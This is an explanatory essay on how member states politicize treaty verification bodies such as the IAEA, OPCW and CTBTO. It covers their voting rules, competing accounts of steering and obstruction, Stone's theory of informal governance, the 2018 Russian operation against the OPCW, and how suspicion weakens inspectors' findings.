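# Politicization of Treaty Verification Bodies by Their Member States

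## How treaty verification bodies work and where politics can enter

A treaty verification body is an international organization that checks whether states comply with a treaty. Three of them deal with nuclear and chemical weapons: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), both in Vienna, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each has a secretariat, the permanent staff who collect and analyze evidence under a single head, and governing organs, the boards, councils and conferences where member states vote. Politics can enter because the states under inspection also pay the inspectors, choose the head of the secretariat and vote on what to do with the findings. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence have started to study how these bodies cope with this.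 *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines the IAEA and the OPCW for that purpose.

### The three organizations

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to run safeguards, the system of declarations, measurements and inspections for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also verifies compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The agency had 178 members in 2024. They all meet once a year in the General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions that matter for verification. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. It also forbids the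 Director General and the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and requires each member not to try to influence them. Much of the trouble arises because the Director General must answer to a Board made up of member states while staying independent of those states individually.

The OPCW carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and has 193 states parties. Its inspectors verify the destruction of declared stocks, visit sites and investigate alleged attacks. Under Article VIII of the convention, every member sits in the Conference of the States Parties, 41 sit on the Executive Council, and a Director-General leads the Technical Secretariat. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for four years, renewable once. The IAEA Statute sets no such limit on terms, but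 its independence clauses are nearly the same as the convention's.

The CTBTO looks for nuclear explosions, which the 1996 test-ban treaty forbids for both military and civilian purposes (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

The main instrument of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors. The states that have signed the treaty govern the organization through a Preparatory Commission. Robert Floyd has headed its Provisional Technical Secretariat as Executive Secretary since August 2021 (CTBTO, *Robert Floyd Executive Secretary*). The Commission is "preparatory" and the Secretariat "provisional" because the treaty is not in force, since nuclear-armed states including the United States, Russia and China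 withhold ratification (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### From evidence to enforcement

A suspected violation passes through four stages, and different people control each one. Iran's case went through all four. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear program, and the IAEA sent inspectors.

At the evidence stage, the secretariat shares control with the state under suspicion. On paper, IAEA inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. But the agency must consult the state before designating inspectors, and the state may send its own officials with them, provided they do not slow the work. Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, members should pass on information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so other governments can also influence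 the evidence by choosing what to share. The OPCW has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which one member can request against another at short notice and which the target may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop one only if three quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page.

The secretariat then reports its findings. IAEA inspectors who find a breach must inform the Director General, and the Statute requires the Director General to "thereupon transmit" their report to the Board, but it leaves considerable discretion over how the report is phrased. The OPCW has a lower threshold for reporting. Its Secretariat must tell the Council of "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" that it could not resolve with the state concerned, so the Council can learn of a problem long before anyone has proved a violation.

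Governments make the next decisions. If the IAEA Board decides that a state has broken its obligations (a non-compliance finding), it must call on the state to put things right and must report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as it did with Iran. The OPCW Council has more latitude. It consults the state, may set a deadline for redress, and then takes further action "to the extent that" it thinks more is necessary. The Council takes only cases "of particular gravity and urgency" directly to the United Nations.

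Both organizations can impose some penalties themselves. The IAEA Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator. The OPCW cannot expel members, but it can take away their rights, and in July 2026 it restored the voting rights it had taken from Syria (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Wasil and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the IAEA's limits when they write that it has no authority to act directly, but they are right that it cannot compel states to comply. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, or authorize force. It imposed a series of sanctions on Iran.

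The veto applies only at this last stage. A Security Council resolution of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States), according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). On the IAEA Board and the OPCW Council, each of these countries has one vote when it holds a seat. A permanent member can therefore be outvoted on whether an ally broke the rules and still block any punishment. The CTBTO has no comparable process yet. It gathers and shares data, and governments draw the conclusions.

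### Who gets a seat

The outgoing IAEA Board designates thirteen members of the next one. Ten are the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" worldwide. In practice, three of the Statute's eight geographical areas have no member among those ten, so the Board also designates the most advanced member from each of the three. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, one each from South East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East, and two whose seats move between areas. Elected members must step down after a term. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit, and they sit on the Board that makes this decision.

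This has annoyed other members for as long as the agency has existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, records an Indian warning from 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate it. By the late 1960s the United States itself was speaking of "11 de facto permanent members", and from 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". In 1999 the General Conference agreed to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but two thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment before it takes effect. In 2025 that meant 120 states, and 68 had accepted. At the current rate of fewer than two a year, the remaining 52 would take more than 25 years, and the threshold rises as membership grows. Twelve members belong to no area group and so cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a group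 before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 Conference.

Some governments always have a seat on the Board, while others wait years for one. This does not prove that the designated members distort the Board's findings. They hold 13 of its 35 votes, and some of them are rivals.

The OPCW Council has no permanent seats. Africa and Asia have nine each, Western Europe and its associated states ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five, and one seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Sixteen of the 41 seats go "as a rule" to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Large countries can still lose elections to the Council. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat, receiving 46 votes, and Poland and Estonia took the places, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный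 совет ОЗХО* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that states with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council, as Теляшев (2026) reported for the Russian outlet Vesti in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. Tarabrin called this a leading role, but more than a third of 41 means at least fourteen votes, which is just enough to block a decision of substance and half the number needed to pass one.

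### How the votes add up

The majorities come from the IAEA Statute, from the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* and from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Organ | Decision | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Non-compliance finding, report to the Security Council | More than half of those present and voting |
| IAEA Board | Budget, appointment of the Director General | Two thirds of those present and voting |
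| IAEA General Conference | Finance, amendments, suspension of a member | Two thirds of those present and voting |
| OPCW Executive Council | Matters of substance, including compliance and the draft budget | Two thirds of all members (28 of 41) |
| OPCW Executive Council | Procedure | More than half of all members (21 of 41) |
| OPCW Conference | Matters of substance | Consensus if possible; after a 24-hour delay, two thirds of those present and voting |

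"Present and voting" means that only yes and no votes count, not abstentions. In June 2018 the OPCW Conference voted on whether the organization could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a power known as attribution. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records 82 votes in favor, 24 against and 26 abstentions. The decision passed because 82 is 77 percent of the 106 votes that counted, above the required two-thirds. If abstentions had counted, the 82 votes would have been only 62 percent of 132, and the proposal would have failed.

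The Council's stricter rule blocked a draft budget a few months later, in October 2018. The budget, which included money for the new power, received 27 votes in favor and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, one short of the 28 it needed. The Conference, which counts only the votes cast, then adopted it by 99 to 27. The OPCW describes consensus as the Council's general practice, which may well be true of routine business, but these sessions dealt with disputed matters.

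The difference in counting changes what a government has to do to stop a decision. On the OPCW Council, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. On the IAEA Board, an abstention makes it easier for the rest to pass a resolution, so opponents need actual votes against it. The Board could decide by simple majority to add non-compliance findings to the categories of question that require a two-thirds majority.

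### What politicization means

Politicization means letting members' interests, instead of the treaty's criteria and the evidence, decide what a body investigates, finds or does. It comes in two forms. In steering, a member uses money, appointments, votes or control of evidence to move the body toward the result it wants, as when a large contributor makes its payment depend on the wording of a report. In obstruction, an accused state or its allies block or discredit an investigation, as when a government keeps inspectors away until it has cleaned up a site.

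An accusation of politicization proves very little on its own. After the June 2018 vote, Syria called the decision "politicized" and said that its sponsors had used threats to get it through. Syria may have been objecting fairly to a vote that governments had steered, or obstructing to escape blame. Russia argued that attribution was part of the Security Council's powers, which may be sound law but would also have moved the question to a body where Russia has a veto. Telling a fair objection from obstruction requires examining the evidence and what each government did about it.

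It is also not politicization, in this sense, when a political organ makes a political decision. Governors on the IAEA Board represent governments and present credentials signed by a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "political and security interests" among the considerations that shape the Council's membership. After inspectors establish that a state hid a facility, governments still have to decide whether to give it more time, offer it a deal or report the case to the UN Security Council. The treaties deliberately leave these choices to governments, and they depend on judgments about war, trade and bargaining that technical analysis cannot settle. A Board that decides to wait after reading an accurate report may be making a mistake, but it has not corrupted the report.

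Non-compliance findings are the hard case because whether a state broke its obligations is largely a question of fact and law, yet the IAEA Statute leaves the finding to the Board, a political body. If governors vote to clear a state because it is a friend, or to condemn a rival on thin evidence, they have replaced the treaty's criteria with their own interests, even if they followed every rule of procedure. Some observers mainly blame powerful members for politicization, others blame accused states and their allies, and a third group holds that a political board can do its job without undermining the experts' work.

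### Where pressure can enter

The head of the secretariat is the person most exposed to political pressure. Governments appoint and reappoint the head. Neither the IAEA Statute nor Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out grounds or a procedure for dismissal, but OPCW members still voted out the organization's first Director-General in 2002.

Member states can also gain leverage through funding. Both organizations divide their costs according to the United Nations scale, under which rich countries pay far more than poor ones, so a single large contributor that pays late can leave the budget short. A member loses its vote for not paying only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

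Members can also dispute the mandate, which defines what the secretariat may investigate and what it may say afterwards. If the mandate excludes a question, members don't need to pressure inspectors about it. The 2018 dispute was over the mandate.

Governments can use favors and threats to influence votes in the governing organs, as they do in ordinary diplomacy. The IAEA Board usually votes by show of hands, and any governor can demand a roll call, so a government that has promised an ally its support knows the ally can check how it voted.

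Political influence is hardest for outsiders to see when it works through evidence. Secretariats depend on states for access to sites, intelligence about where to look, and some of the laboratories that analyze their samples. A government can influence an investigation by supplying documents that are accurate but selective, and the inspectors may have no way of knowing what it left out.

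## The view that powerful members steer these bodies

Russia, Iran and China say that the United States and its allies decide what verification bodies investigate and what they conclude. Critics from the Global South and some Western scholars of American power, who are not parties to those governments' disputes, make related arguments. They all generally argue that money, information and access let a few states get their way in the handful of cases they care about most, without rewriting the treaties.

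### The governments' complaint

At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2025, Kirill Lysogorsky, the head of the Russian delegation, asked members whether they would accept a future imposed by "a group of countries with consolidated bloc aspirations". In *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation* (2025), he also spoke of pressure on the Secretariat and of members using the convention to settle political scores. In a right of reply at the same session, Russia accused Western countries of "striving for complete domination in the Organization". China made a similar complaint in milder language. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) criticized a "governance clique" and members who resort to voting too easily.

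Iran makes the same charge against the IAEA. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks of agency reports to Western media before their release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna accused the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). Iran also objects to particular Board resolutions.

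These governments have reasons to discredit the inspectors. Other states accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the IAEA has been investigating Iran for more than twenty years. Russian and Iranian state media also repeat each other's accusations, so ten reports may have only two original sources. Their complaints could still be right, and some are specific enough to assess.

Lysogorsky's best point concerns the Office of Special Missions, which now handles attribution at the OPCW. The Director-General set it up by executive decision, and Lysogorsky said that several delegations had asked to discuss its mandate and received no answer. China also wants all members to decide on the office. Whether or not the OPCW should do attribution, its secretariat expanded its own structure to handle a question that divides the members.

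Lysogorsky also complained that export and import records disagreed for 567 of 1,613 transfers of controlled chemicals in 2024, and that the Secretariat had taken no steps to resolve this. That may be neglect, but it is hard to see which powerful member gains from it. The objection that members now take key decisions by vote, "contrary to the provisions of the Convention", is even weaker, because the convention allows such votes and losing one is not evidence that powerful members steer the organization.

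It would be different if somebody had bought or coerced the votes, as Russia alleges. China Daily reported that after Russia lost its Executive Council seat in 2023, its foreign ministry spoke of "financial and economic blackmail" and threats by Western countries. Russia does have an argument for a seat, because the size of a country's chemical industry counts toward some of them. Its representative told TASS, the state news agency, in 2025 that Russia had 37 percent of the chemical plants the OPCW inspects in Eastern Europe. But Russia first lost its seat the year after it invaded Ukraine, and the invasion gave many governments a reason to vote against it without any threats.

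### From money and information to influence

The general argument starts with money, because a few rich countries pay most of the regular budgets. Yet China, which describes itself as the second-largest contributor to the OPCW, is one of the members complaining about the clique, so paying large compulsory dues evidently does not guarantee influence. Voluntary contributions are a more plausible source of influence, because the donor chooses what to pay for. Russia's Security Council, which advises the president, said in a statement reported by TASS that Britain was the main funder of the OPCW's technical mission in Syria. If so, Britain had the power to affect whether the mission continued, but it does not follow that Britain influenced what the mission found.

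Those who hold this view also point to information and expertise. States with large intelligence services can suggest where inspectors should look, and states with advanced nuclear or chemical industries train many of the inspectors. This is one reason China wants the OPCW Secretariat to hire more staff from developing countries. The Russian Federation (2023) went further and alleged that the OPCW's investigators in the Syrian case had merely compiled five-year-old materials "in a version beneficial to Western countries".

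Diplomats from the designated members of the IAEA Board also have an advantage over those from elected members, because they have time to get to know the procedures, the staff and each other. This argument does not apply to the OPCW. The claim that powerful members steer that body has to rest on voting blocs, which need many willing members.

A powerful state may also have ways to influence these bodies that no treaty mentions. Press TV's *‘Serious violation’* (2026) reports Iran's claim that American pressure led Austria, which hosts the IAEA, to keep Iran's nuclear chief out of the agency's General Conference in September 2026.

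Together, these advantages would let a few states prevail when the stakes are high without changing any formal rule. So far, this shows only that they could prevail. It also doesn't explain why the other members mostly stay, when they are free to object, vote against the powerful states or leave.

### Stone's theory of informal governance

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argued that international organizations run on two sets of rules, one written and one unwritten. In his account, the unwritten rules exist mainly to benefit powerful states and sometimes override the written ones.

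*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result outside the normal channels, at some sacrifice, for instance by lobbying the head of the organization. Structural power comes from a state having an attractive alternative to the organization that would hurt the other members if the state took it. This alternative benefits the state most when the state never has to use it, because everyone already knows that it could.

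A state with a good alternative to an international body cannot convincingly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests, because it can leave instead of complying. Weaker states lack such an alternative, so others believe their promises. According to Stone, this makes a tacit exchange possible. The weaker states let the leading state take temporary control when its strong interests are at stake, and in return they get a larger share of formal control in ordinary times than their strength would earn them.

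A hypothetical example shows why they might agree. Suppose a small state gains 10 from membership in an ordinary year and loses 30 in a year when the leading state overrides the rules. If the leading state left, membership would be worth only 2 a year to each remaining state. With an override one year in ten, the small state averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so it is better off tolerating the overrides than losing the leading state. With an override one year in five, the average falls to 2, and if overrides are any more frequent, the small state is better off if the leading state leaves.

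A powerful state can therefore push only so far. *A theory of international organization*, the second chapter of Stone's book, defines legitimacy in terms of voluntary participation, so a state that abuses its privileges erodes the legitimacy that made the organization useful to it. Meddling must have consequences for the state, usually bad publicity, or it would become routine, but if they were too severe the leading state might disengage. Stone saw both disengagement and excessive influence in the conduct of the United States. It sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support its policies in Yugoslavia and Iraq, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) came to favor American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

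On this view, a body's design also affects how easily powerful members can influence it. Courts are hard to influence informally, because judges must give legal reasons and any attempt to pressure them looks improper. Executives with wide discretion are the easiest to influence. Assemblies of states fall in between, since their debates are visible but a powerful member can still shape the agenda beforehand.

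Stone's evidence comes from the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the European Union, none of which inspects weapons. The statistical part uses IMF records of which loan conditions the Fund enforced, changed or waived to test whether exceptions went to countries that mattered to the United States and needed money urgently. Other scholars in the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013 gave power less weight in some organizations. Kleine, for example, argued that informal practice in EU lawmaking mostly helps governments accommodate each other's domestic troubles.

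### What the theory implies for inspectors

If Stone is right, a verification body should do most of its work fairly. Inspectors would follow the rules when counting fuel rods and chemical drums in nearly every country, and departures from the rules would cluster in a few cases that a leading state cares about intensely. A good average record would therefore not refute the steering view, and a test of it would have to examine those few cases.

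If this view is right, powerful members would also put most of their pressure on the secretariat, because it has the most discretion over how a report is worded, when it is released and which tip to follow up first. Interfering in a board vote is more public and politically riskier. Members would openly threaten to cut funds or remove a head only rarely, after quieter methods had failed. The removal of José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, at American urging in 2002 would fit this pattern.

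Structural power works differently here than in finance. Instead of relying on inspectors, a state can rely on its own intelligence and, at the extreme, military force, and doing so hurts others. After the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Tehran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption of IAEA monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A Director General who knows that a member might attack if inspections seem too soft has a reason to take that member's concerns seriously, even without being asked.

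The theory does not limit this behavior to Western countries. Where several states are strong, Stone expects them to share and negotiate informal influence, which implies that Russia and China also seek exceptions for friendly states.

The main difficulty with this view is testing it. The IMF kept a record of each waiver, whereas the IAEA keeps most of its inspection results confidential. Outsiders mostly see open confrontations, which are unusual on Stone's account. Proponents can always say that the real influence was hidden, which makes the theory compatible with any evidence.

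### A count of 128 agreements

Critics from the Global South are often more interested in who bears the burden of inspection and who can challenge it than in who lobbied whom. In June 2026, a small team at Apart Research's three-day *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* tried to measure this in arms-control agreements, with proposals for an "IAEA for AI" in mind. It used a database of 128 agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

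The team coded each agreement for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance duties) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, but recourse lagged behind both. Bilateral treaties concentrated inspection rights and heavy obligations, while multilateral treaties offered more consultation but weaker inspection powers.

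This result is suggestive but should not carry much weight. One member of the team did the coding for a hackathon project, and deciding how much recourse a treaty offers takes judgment. Part of the result also seems to follow from the definitions. An agreement that lets inspectors in will normally require the host to receive them and keep records, so access and burden would rise together even under a fair regime.

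A pattern across all 128 agreements in the database, which runs from 1817 to 2021, is also weak evidence about the IAEA or the OPCW. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counted only 31 agreements with any mechanism for verifying compliance, and 99 such mechanisms in total. International institutions run about a fifth of these mechanisms. In most of the rest, the parties inspect each other, and a state that dislikes a finding can retaliate by hindering the other side's inspectors.

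Even so, recourse probably matters more for these two than for most. Challenge verifications are the most adversarial kind, and Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 in the data. If a powerful rival did steer the inspectors against a state, that state would have few formal ways to contest the result. The coding does not show how often this happens.

### Unequal obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

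The oldest complaint about nuclear inspection is that it does not apply equally to all states, which the coding cannot capture. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognizes the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, while these five admit inspectors only to civilian facilities that they volunteer. In exchange, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and critics say that after more than fifty years they have not kept the promise. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and built nuclear weapons.

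Russia and China, two of the loudest critics of Western steering, are on the privileged side of this divide. The complaint about the divide itself comes from states without nuclear weapons.

The inequality is written into the treaty, and the states that joined accepted it in return for access to civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbors. An inspector who examines a reactor in Brazil and leaves an American warhead alone is applying the treaty's criteria correctly. This is not politicization, because no member's interests have displaced those criteria. The bargain may be unjust, and weaker states may have had little choice about signing it, but neither would mean that anyone has corrupted the inspectors.

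The bargain also fits Stone's theory rather badly. In the book's *Conclusions*, Stone describes formal rules as generally designed to protect the weak, and informal influence as serving the strong. In the nuclear case, the formal rules favor the strong, who don't need informal influence to keep inspectors away from their weapons. A treaty can avoid this arrangement, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by applying the same prohibitions to all its members. Russia destroyed its declared stockpile under OPCW verification, and China reports more than 500 inspections of its chemical industry.

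The five nuclear-weapon states have an opportunity to steer the IAEA Board because they sit on it almost continuously and vote on whether others have broken safeguards obligations that do not bind the five in the same way. They can set a harsh precedent without much fear that the Board will apply it to them, or a lenient one to help an ally. To show that they had done so, a critic would need to compare states with the same obligations and similar breaches, and find that the Board had treated one of their allies more leniently than a rival.

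## The view that accused states and their allies do the politicizing

The Western governments that Russia and Iran accuse of steering verification bodies see obstruction by states accused of violations as the real problem. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reports in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* that the OPCW's 2018 review conference ended without an agreed final document. The British representative, she writes, blamed "a very small minority" who had used chemical weapons or defended those who did. Russia blamed the West. France and 65 other states issued a separate declaration calling for stronger verification.

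These governments also defend the inspectors. McLeish records that at the same conference Germany called the OPCW's fact-finding missions in Syria "professional and impartial", and Britain said that supporting attribution was "not about choosing sides in big power politics". The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Cyber attack on OPCW "serious and worrying"* (2018) described the organization as the guarantor of the global ban. On this view, the accusation of politicization is what politicizes the inspectors' work, because it shifts the debate from evidence to motives.

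### How an accused state can escape a finding

A state that has broken a treaty may face evidence that is hard to refute, such as traces of nerve agent in a victim's blood. Other laboratories can check the chemistry but not the investigators' motives, so instead of disputing the result, the state does better to question who took the sample, who pays them and what authority they had.

An accused state can also withhold evidence. Åke Sellström, a chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq in the 1990s, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Iraq handed over its older chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but kept the rest of its programs. Its first declaration was three pages long, and inspectors spent most of eight years getting Iraq to produce the final one, which had more than ten thousand pages. Syria's declaration was also incomplete. In October 2018 the British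 ambassador to the OPCW, Peter Wilson, told the Executive Council that inspectors were still finding gaps in it after more than four years (Wilson 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*).

If inspectors still reach a finding against the accused state, an ally on the Security Council can veto any punishment. The earlier steps make that veto less embarrassing, because poor access leaves gaps in the inspectors' report that the accused state cites as proof of bias, and the ally can then claim to be defending proper standards. Consensus rules also help the accused state. In 2018 Syria opposed any mention in the review conference's final document of an investigation that had found it responsible for chemical attacks.

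Western governments regard the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, as a typical case. On March 4, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team took samples from the site and blood from the three people exposed, and confirmed the British finding that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union.

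McLeish's *The Skripal case* describes Russia's response. Russia called the accusation unfounded and sent the OPCW a list of questions asking for the names of the team's leader and of the laboratories, which the Secretariat does not disclose. A Russian defense ministry chemist argued that any well-equipped modern laboratory could make the substance. The Russian ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, said that the convention did not allow this kind of assistance and proposed a joint British-Russian inquiry. The British delegation said it had by then heard more than 24 contradictory explanations. Canada called the proposal for a joint inquiry a "time-wasting attempt at legal obfuscation", while Panama urged the two countries to talk. Only six Council members voted for the proposal.

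Some of this was reasonable. The chemist's point was relevant because identifying a poison does not identify the poisoner. An accused party also normally wants to see the evidence. Shulgin's conditions are harder to defend, because Russia would accept an investigation's conclusions only with "the mandatory participation of the Russian side". Russia could then have disqualified any inquiry by not taking part.

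### The operation against the OPCW in April 2018

On April 13, nine days after that vote, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and a British partner service. The Dutch expelled them the same day and kept their equipment. Defense Minister Ank Bijleveld made this public on October 4 in a letter to parliament. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2018), the four were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks with equipment that could intercept or manipulate Wi-Fi traffic.

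The four had traveled on diplomatic passports and left the equipment in the trunk of a rental car parked next to the OPCW, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, which announced an indictment on the day of the Dutch letter. They had €20,000 and $20,000 in cash and tried to destroy their phones when the Dutch caught them (Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately*). One of the phones had been activated near GRU headquarters in Moscow on April 9, and one of the men still had the receipt for an April 10 taxi ride from a GRU barracks to the airport, The Independent reported.

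Their next target was apparently a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, which one of them had looked up on his laptop. Spiez is a designated laboratory, meaning that the OPCW has tested and approved it to analyze samples. According to the US indictment, it was analyzing chemical agents, including the one from Salisbury. The trip illustrates why the Secretariat keeps such laboratories' names confidential, though there is no evidence that it was connected with Russia's request for the names.

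The Western case rests largely on timing. The OPCW was checking the British analysis of the Salisbury poison and was about to examine evidence from the Syrian town of Douma, the site of an alleged chemical attack on April 7. Wilson told the Council that this was "unlikely to be a coincidence". Britain's Europe minister, Alan Duncan, accused the GRU of "trying to clean up Russia's own mess". In *Minister for Europe statement*, Duncan added that GRU teams in Russia had also targeted the OPCW's computers remotely in April and had posed as Swiss federal authorities in emails to its staff in May. If so, the GRU kept targeting the OPCW after its team was caught in The Hague. The OPCW (2018) confirmed that it had seen more cyber activity since early that year but did not name a culprit.

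None of this establishes the officers' motive. The head of Dutch military intelligence, Onno Eichelsheim, said it was "impossible to be sure" from the technical evidence. British officials told reporters only that discrediting the investigation "could have well been" the motive, according to PoliticsHome's *Revealed Russian spies tried to hack chemical weapons lab investigating Salisbury attack*.

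The best clue to the officers' motive is what their unit allegedly did to anti-doping agencies. According to the US indictment, two of the four men went to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne in 2016 to hack officials who were investigating Russian doping. GRU officers posing as activists then published private information about some 250 athletes, altered some of the documents, and contacted about 186 reporters to publicize the material. Files stolen from the OPCW could have been used the same way. These are accusations, though, and the officers may only have wanted to know what the laboratory had found. Spying on inspectors, while serious, is not in itself obstruction.

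Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the men's visit to The Hague a "routine trip" and said they had not hidden their arrival, DW reported. He also pointed out that the Dutch had not protested at the time, according to The Moscow Times (2018). It is fair to ask why the Dutch stayed silent for six months, but their silence does not explain the equipment in the car. Lavrov confirmed that Russian "specialists" had been in The Hague, so the dispute is about what they were doing there. The evidence comes from the Dutch, British and American governments, all of which had quarrels with Russia, but the Dutch showed much of it in public.

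The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Executive Council the following week that the Secretariat had found "no evidence of information compromise". McLeish found that, in published statements at that session, mainly Western countries expressed concern and called the operation an attack on the OPCW's integrity, while others did not mention it. The OPCW's public website had no comment from Russia. Members split similarly in that session's vote on money for attribution.

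A government that stayed silent may have believed the Dutch but not wanted to quarrel with Russia or endorse another country's intelligence. Still, every member had an interest in the OPCW's network being secure, because they all send it confidential declarations about their chemical industries. If members split along their usual political lines even over the security of the inspectors' computers, the Secretariat can't expect much united support when a powerful member attacks it.

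### Why doubt pays

An accused state gains a good deal if other governments think the inspectors might be corrupt, even without proof. A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a state has broken a treaty, and that an honest verification body reports a violation in 90 percent of real cases and, by mistake, in 5 percent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 are violations, and the body reports 270 of them. It also wrongly accuses 35 of the 700 innocent states. Its reports are therefore correct in 270 of 305 cases, so a report raises the chance of a violation from 30 to about 89 percent.

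If the audience thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone made the body report a violation regardless of the facts, the same report is weaker evidence. The chance of a report when there was a violation rises only from 90 to 92 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), but the chance when there was none rises from 5 to 24 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). The audience now expects 276 correct reports and 168 false ones per 1,000 cases, so a report raises the chance of a violation only to 276 ÷ 444, or about 62 percent.

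| Suspected chance that the body had to report a violation | Chance of a violation after its report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% |

The first few percentage points of suspicion weaken a report the most. A government that wants to be 75 percent sure before it supports sanctions would act on the report if it trusted the inspectors completely, but not if it thought there was a one-in-ten chance that someone had dictated their findings. This could explain why a state would put out two dozen contradictory stories, since it doesn't need anyone to believe a particular one.

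Better science would help little. Even if honest inspectors never made a mistake, the 20 percent suspicion would remain, and an accusation would raise the estimated chance of a violation only to 300 ÷ 440, or 68 percent. Reports that clear a state keep their full value because the audience suspects only pressure to accuse, so a state that attacks the inspectors for accusing it can still cite them when they clear it.

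The arithmetic is the same whether or not the suspicion is justified. If powerful members do dictate one report in five, 62 percent is the right level of belief, and their interference has devalued the honest reports along with the dictated ones. If the accusation is false but people believe it, the honest reports lose just as much value. The National Defense University's *Weapons of Mass Destruction & Strategic Communications*, an American military publication, similarly warns that false denials and false accusations both weaken the norm against chemical weapons.

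Mallory Stewart, in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*, argues that Syria and its allies did the politicizing in the Syrian case. Stewart, who worked at an American national laboratory, calls their campaign "an almost unmitigated success" from Syria's point of view, because it dampened public outrage and gave governments an excuse to do nothing. Stewart proposes that inspectors be as open as possible about their evidence, their mistakes and their possible biases. This makes sense, since suspicion harms inspectors more than their errors do.

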